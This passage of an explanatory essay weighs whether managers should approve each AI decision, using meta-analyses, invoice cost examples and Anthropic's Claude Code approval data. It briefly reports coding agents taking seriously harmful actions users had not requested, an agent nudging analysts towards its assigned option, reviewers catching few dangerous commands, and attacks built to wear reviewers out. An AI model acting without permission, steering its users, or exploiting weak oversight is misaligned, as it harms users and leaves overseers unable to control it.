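Training people to resist bad advice doesn't necessarily make them accept good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification and could then switch to the one an AI recommended. The cadets switched to a wrong answer less often (3.9% against 9.0%), but they were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. In the formula, the cadets had a higher *d* but not a lower *f*.

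The largest collection of results is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 420 papers on people working with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

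These two comparisons answer different questions. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who handled invoices by hand with software plus a manager's approval. If results improve, the manager may credit her approval. To find out whether she is right, the company has to compare the new arrangement with the software alone.

Whether a person adds anything depends mostly on who is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments by the same three researchers. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. So adding a person may improve decisions when a company first buys its software but worsen them after a few updates, if the AI has become better than the person.

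Neither meta-analysis is specifically about approval. In many of the experiments, people use AI while doing the work themselves, and results vary widely across experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues also had AI agents search for the 420 papers and extract the data, with only small human checks. Only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone.

### Responsibility, fairness and rare large losses

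An approval step can be worth keeping even if it loses money on the average payment, because it makes clear who is responsible for a decision. This matters to auditors and to suppliers who want an explanation.

Feeling responsible doesn't necessarily make people check better, though. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants select job applicants with an AI-based dashboard. Some read that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. Only those told about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* similarly found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

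A company can also assign responsibility without requiring approval. Wiles advises giving each AI agent a named owner who answers for its mistakes. But an owner who can't influence what the agent does would be accountable without having control, which is one reason managers want to keep making the decisions themselves.

In fairness to the people affected, the formula should also include their losses. If software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the company may lose very little, because it hires someone almost as good. Suppose that 5% of rejections are wrong, a reviewer would catch half of these errors, and each error costs the company €200. Reviewing a rejection then saves the company €5 on average, far less than the €30 the review costs. If each wrong rejection also costs the applicant €5,000, the average saving for the company and applicant together is €130. The review is then worthwhile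 overall, but the company has no financial reason to pay for it. This is one argument for legal duties of human oversight.

A person may also notice circumstances that the software ignores. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, invited Greek teachers to comment on AI grading. Three-quarters of the comments that expressed reservations concerned moral or ethical blind spots, such as the AI ignoring a pupil's illness or family difficulties.

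The same teachers did not always protect their pupils from unfair grades. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw a piece of work with a list showing which of its five answers were correct, along with a grade of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. When the work deserved 8, teachers who believed an AI had given the grade ended up 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair grade than those who believed a colleague had, after statistical adjustment. When the work deserved 2, the label made no significant difference. So the AI label made teachers more likely to leave a mistake that hurt the pupil, but not one that helped. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers. If recruiters behave the same way, they will be least likely to correct the software when it wrongly rejects someone.

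Reviewers have biases too. *Man and machine* describes a study in which race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. An approval step gives applicants a human hearing, which they may value for its own sake, but it doesn't ensure that the hearing is fair.

Rare large losses are the best financial argument for approval. Suppose that, besides its ordinary errors, the invoice software pays a fraudster €400,000 once in every 10,000 payments. If the manager would catch 90% of these frauds, her approval is worth another €36 per payment. At the 1% error rate, that turns a loss of €24.80 per payment into a gain of €11.20.

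The argument depends on the manager catching 90% of these payments. At 1,000 invoices a month, she would see one about every ten months, after approving thousands of harmless invoices. If she caught only 13.6% of them, as the testers did with dangerous commands, approval would gain €5.44 from the rare cases and still lose money overall. Fraudsters can also deliberately make these payments harder to catch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

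A very large payment may also get more attention than an ordinary one. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they examine plans more carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

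## Can other forms of control, or experience, replace prior approval?

The finance manager can stop signing every payment and still keep some control over the software. The table shows how the main alternatives to prior approval would work in her department.

| Form of control | What the finance manager can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop or reverse a scheduled payment | She may not look in time |
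| Limits | Let the software pay small invoices and send her the rest | Wrong payments within the limits go through |
| Notification | Read a message about each payment, or each unusual one | A message alone stops nothing |
| After-the-fact review | Check a sample of last month's payments | The money has already gone |
| Right to adjust | Change the software's settings or its output | She may make the results worse |
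| Third-party oversight | Rely on a colleague, an auditor or another program to check | She has to trust the checker |

The company needs an alternative that stops wrong payments and that managers accept, and the same one may not do both.

### What a confirmation step adds

An alternative to prior approval has to replace the control people feel when they approve each action. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, measured that feeling of control with employees in Germany. Participants played an employee arranging a business trip from Hamburg to Munich with a chatbot that could operate other software. The chatbot carried out each step for one group as soon as it had the necessary details, and asked the other group for confirmation first.

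Participants then rated the chatbot on trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The autonomy questions come close to measuring perceived control, with statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done". The analysis covers 462 people, though the abstract gives 451. None of the five ratings differed significantly between the groups. Testing all five together showed a small difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.047), but this test doesn't show which ratings account for it.

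With about 230 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, so confirmation may have added a little perceived control, but probably not much. One reason could be that participants had asked for the trip themselves, so each confirmation repeated a request they had just made, whereas the finance manager hasn't asked for any of the payments her software proposes. The trip was also imaginary, so nobody lost money if it went wrong. The researchers collected the data for each version in a separate phase, so the groups may have differed in something other than the confirmations.

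Hennekeuser and colleagues recommend automatic execution for routine actions and confirmation for high-stakes ones such as money transfers. This recommendation is plausible, but they tested only one routine task.

### Vetoes, limits and notification

People who use AI agents to write software can already choose to interrupt the agent while it works instead of approving each action beforehand. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted it in 5% of turns (the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), while experienced users, who approved fewer actions beforehand, interrupted it in around 9%.

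Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. It could also mean that people objected just as often but had to do so by interrupting, because with approvals turned off they could no longer refuse an action. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users therefore often used their veto to steer the agent, not only to prevent harm.

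A veto suits software development because people can undo most mistakes. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface appeared to be irreversible. A finance manager, however, would have to stop a supplier payment before the money leaves.

Where prior approval loses money, a veto may lose money too. A manager who checks a random half of the scheduled payments prevents half the losses that full approval would prevent and spends half the time. In the invented example, when the software is wrong 1% of the time, approving every payment loses €24.80 per payment, and checking a random half still loses €12.40 per scheduled payment.

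She does much better if she knows which payments to check. Suppose a set of rules flags 50 of every 1,000 payments, including eight of the ten wrong ones. She checks only the flagged payments and again catches half the errors among them, which saves four payments of €5,000, or €20,000. Wrongly stopping 2% of the 42 correct payments costs about €840, and her time costs €1,500. The gain is €17,660, or nearly €18 for each of the 1,000 payments.

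Some companies already have people review only exceptional decisions when software makes too many to approve individually. For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten executives in Spain whose companies used AI in airlines, hotels, banking and retail. A hotel chain's pricing system may set a price every day for each room type in each hotel for every future date. A person looks at a price only if the system flags it as exceptional. The executives considered automatic alarms and containment necessary in fast systems because a person would react too late.

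A limit on the size of each payment also needs a limit on the total. If the software can pay any invoice under €500 without approval, a fraudster could take €40,000 with 81 invoices just under €500. A cap of €5,000 a day would spread the same fraud over eight days, which gives somebody time to notice.

Limits can also depend on how sure the software is. *Prescribing Partnership* describes a framework for deciding what to delegate based on the AI's uncertainty and the task's importance. In tests on clinical coding, which turns medical records into standard codes, the system reduced effort by 45% and scored 0.82 against 0.74 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong codes, where 1 is perfect. These results measure performance, not whether managers would accept the arrangement.

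*Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) discusses systems that adjust their autonomy during a task, based on the task's demands and the user's behaviour. This could spare the finance manager some interruptions, but she might find it harder to predict which payments will be sent to her.

An agent can also stop and ask for human input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In a sample of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Stopping only helps if the agent recognises when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

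Notification alone gives the manager information but no power over the decision. It may still affect acceptance, as it did when Schaap and colleagues let people see an algorithm's choices in advance. But the finance manager would probably stop reading if she received a message for each of 1,000 payments a month. She would then have the same list as before, and money would leave the account whether she read it or not.

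### Checking afterwards

After-the-fact review can be much cheaper than approval because the manager doesn't have to look at everything. Checking 50 of last month's 1,000 payments would cost €1,500 of her time at €30 each, compared with €30,000 for all of them. If she catches half of the errors in her sample, she will find about one a month if the software gets 4% of payments wrong, and about one every four months if it gets 1% wrong. She would need several months to tell good software from bad. Her review would improve later payments, but it would recover earlier ones only if the suppliers agreed to return the money.

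The executives also changed what they checked over time. When a system was new, they examined many individual cases in detail. Once it had proved reliable, they moved to overall results, such as a hotel's revenue per available room. Salgado-Criado warns that the people responsible may then rely on the system too much and fail to notice if it deteriorates.

Reviewing decisions afterward works poorly if nobody learns what would have happened under a different decision. When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the company never sees that person do the job, so its records contain no evidence of the mistake. A recruiter could reassess a sample of rejected applications, but that would only show where the recruiter disagrees with the software. After-the-fact review is therefore weak in HR, where managers were already less accepting of AI.

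Salgado-Criado also questions whether approving every decision counts as oversight. On this account, a person who approves each decision is part of the process that makes it, while an overseer must stand outside that process and have the authority to change it or take it over. The finance manager might oversee the software better by reviewing monthly results and being able to switch it off than by approving every decision.

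The interviews took place between March and May 2023, mostly concerned low-risk systems such as pricing and forecasting, and covered only companies that had already adopted AI. They show what some managers do instead of approving each decision, but don't measure whether those managers feel in control.

### Being able to adjust the system

The best-known evidence that limited control can replace full control comes from three forecasting studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants had a financial incentive to forecast accurately and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held in all three studies, even when the researchers severely restricted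 the changes participants could make.

Giving people a little control may greatly increase acceptance, which appeals to companies. But in Sele and Chugunova's later experiment, the right to change an algorithm's estimates led only a few more people to accept it, and their changes made the estimates slightly worse.

The two results on accuracy can both be right because they come from different comparisons. Suppose a forecaster working alone is off by 25 points on average, the algorithm by 17, and the algorithm with human changes by 18. If 40% of people use the algorithm when they can't change it, the average error is 0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 25 = 21.8 points. If 70% use it when they can, the average is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 25 = 20.1 points. The changes make the algorithm's forecasts worse on average, but the group does better because fewer people rely on their own, less accurate forecasts. In Sele and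 Chugunova's experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was another person whose estimates were just as accurate, so attracting people to the algorithm didn't improve accuracy in this way.

In this example, a company that can require its staff to use the algorithm would therefore do best to forbid changes. Allowing changes helps when people would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm, which managers with a budget can do.

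In business, the right to adjust usually means changing the system's priorities instead of its individual outputs. A data science director at a retail chain told Salgado-Criado that the algorithm was set to optimise profit margins, but that store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, and someone then had to change the model directly. Such a change affects every later decision, so it gives a manager more actual control than correcting prices one at a time, but also more opportunity to do damage. Dietvorst and colleagues' studies don't cover cases like this, because participants modified forecasts and their changes had no effect on a shop or a bank account.

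### Checks by somebody else

A manager who gives up her own approval may still want someone to check the system. Zysk and colleagues compared having someone check the system with being able to adjust it. Their 181 participants, 30 years old on average, played a team lead filling a vacancy. For each of three applicants, they rated the person's fit for the job, saw a recommendation from an invented AI system, and then gave a final rating.

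The researchers measured how far each recommendation moved the rating, using the weight of advice:

(final rating − first rating) ÷ (recommended rating − first rating)

A participant who first gives an applicant 40 points, sees a recommendation of 80 and then changes the score to 50 has a weight of advice of (50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the recommendation, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

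| What participants knew about the recommendation | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| It came from the AI system | 0.06 |
| It came from the AI system after they had set its priorities | 0.30 |
| It came from a colleague who had used the AI system | 0.25 |
| It came from the AI system and an experienced colleague had verified it | 0.33 |

After correction for several comparisons, only the recommendations that a colleague had verified had a significantly greater influence than those of the AI system alone (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125). The result for setting the priorities narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.023). These results don't show that a colleague's check is better than adjusting the system, because the two had almost the same influence (0.33 and 0.30) and each group had fewer than 50 people. The researchers also compared the group that set priorities with both colleague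 groups together and found no significant difference (p = 0.904).

The settings were fake. Participants could choose, for example, how much weight to give work experience or communication skills, but they all saw the same recommendations whatever they chose. If the settings did raise the weight of advice, they did so without giving anyone actual control over the system. Fake settings would be an easy but bad way to win over reluctant managers.

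Zysk and colleagues didn't measure how much control people felt. Every participant made the final rating, so even the group with the least control had more than a manager whose software hires without prior approval. The researchers suggest that this may be why direct control added less than they expected. A greater weight of advice isn't necessarily good, because a manager who knows that a colleague has checked a recommendation may check it less herself.

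The earlier research on third parties that Zysk and colleagues review is mixed. People were no more willing to follow advice from a person who used AI than advice from AI alone, but customers reacted more favourably when a human was clearly in control of the AI. Perhaps people want to know what the third party did, and a colleague who merely uses a system may not have questioned it.

A colleague who checks every recommendation beforehand also costs the company as much as a manager who does. The company could save money by using a program instead. Anthropic's coding agent has such a program, an automatic check that began to replace approval prompts by default in August 2026. In Anthropic's controlled test, the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user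 for approval.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, whereas in the test people and the program were given the same commands.

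A checker of this kind can protect a company without making its managers feel more in control. They have handed approval to a second system, and may want to know how often it is wrong and who is responsible for its mistakes. The finance manager could test it with planted errors, just as she could test a human reviewer.

### Keeping a sense of control after delegating

People can also adapt on their own when they hand work to AI. In *A Human-in-Control Model*, Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026) theorize that workers adapt to sharing a task with AI through four pathways, each with its own mix of two kinds of control from psychology. Primary control means changing the environment to suit oneself, and secondary control means changing oneself to suit the environment.

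Their 2022 paper describes four responses that show how the two kinds of control combine with trust. These responses differ from the 2026 pathways. The invoice examples are added here for illustration.

| Response | Trusts the AI with this task? | Kind of control | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | Yes | Primary | She uses the fraud scores and investigates doubtful cases |
| Duplicate | No | Primary | She ignores the scores and checks the invoices again |
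| Delegate | Yes | Secondary | She lets the software pay and enjoys the relief |
| Withdraw | No | Secondary | She stops concerning herself with payments |

Each response can help a person feel in control, but their effects on the company differ. Duplicating brings back the cost of checking every invoice, which was probably unplanned. Withdrawing leaves nobody watching, and Afiouni and Pinsonneault warn that persistent withdrawal can alienate people from their work. A company that asked its managers only whether they felt in control might not be able to tell a manager who investigates doubtful cases from one who has stopped looking.

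Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2023), in *Human-in-Control*, add that these states are temporary. Feedback about the AI's performance can lead a person to adjust and, in extreme cases, to come to feel no control at all. The finance manager might delegate happily for a year, then start duplicating the software's work after one payment to a fraudster.

The 2026 model also covers people who want to delegate but whose workplace restricts it. It calls the fit between a worker's preference for delegating and the work environment "contextual congruence". A manager who wants software to pay small invoices, but must sign for each one, may feel that the approval step takes control away from her. If so, letting managers choose between approval, a veto and a spending limit might protect their sense of control better than imposing any one of them. This is still a prediction from theory. Managers may also be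 able to refuse a system, while workers often have to adapt to one that somebody else bought.

### Does experience raise acceptance?

If people learn to trust AI by using it, managers' reluctance to give up prior approval may fade. In the survey of software developers, those with more AI experience tended to accept more autonomy, but it was unclear which came first. Records of what people do with an AI agent are more informative than survey answers.

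In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that trust accumulates steadily. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when approval of each action was still the default, so those who ran sessions without it had chosen to turn it off.

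The same rise could appear even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 80 of 100 new users are cautious and turn approvals off in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are bold and do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If only eight of the cautious users and 12 of the bold ones are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the average doubles to (8 × 10% + 12 × 60%) ÷ 20 = 40% because cautious users were more likely to leave. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the early and late sessions of the same people.

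Even following the same people wouldn't completely isolate the effect of learning. By the time a person reaches 750 sessions, months after signing up, the agent has improved and the person may be using it for different tasks. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had learned to let the agent work or because they had less to correct.

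People may also give up approval because they are tired of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off approvals or told the agent to stop asking about commands of a certain type, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals off. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted the automatic check because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing approvals entirely. Someone who gives up approval for this reason hasn't necessarily come to trust the software. And now that the automatic check is the default on many plans, the share of users who work without prompts is weaker evidence of what they prefer.

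Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has data that separate a person's skill from the choice of task. A program rated how well users understood the problem in about 400,000 sessions. A novice's instruction typically set off about five actions by the agent, and an expert's about 12, or 2.4 times as many. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-level scale went with 9% more actions, or about 1.4 times as many over four steps (1.09⁴). Much of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect who the experts are and what they work on, but not all of it. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not experience with AI, and more actions per instruction don't necessarily mean fewer approvals.

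People in these sessions made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The Italian managers similarly kept the commitment to a decision and left the enactment to AI. This way of sharing control may be less stable than it looks, because people who keep the important choices don't always make them independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with the coding agent, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was assigned at random, it didn't reflect which option was better, and analysts who ignored it would have matched it about half the time when choosing between two options.

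None of these studies follows the same managers over time. Coding agents also give their users faster feedback than most managers get. A developer often finds out within minutes whether a program works, while an HR manager may need a year to judge a new employee and never learns how the applicants the software rejected would have performed. Experience could therefore raise acceptance for invoices but barely change it for hiring. A large company could test this by introducing software that acts without prior approval in randomly chosen departments a year before the others. Every few months, it would ask all its managers, including those who gave up on the software, how much control they feel and whether they would keep or extend such a system.
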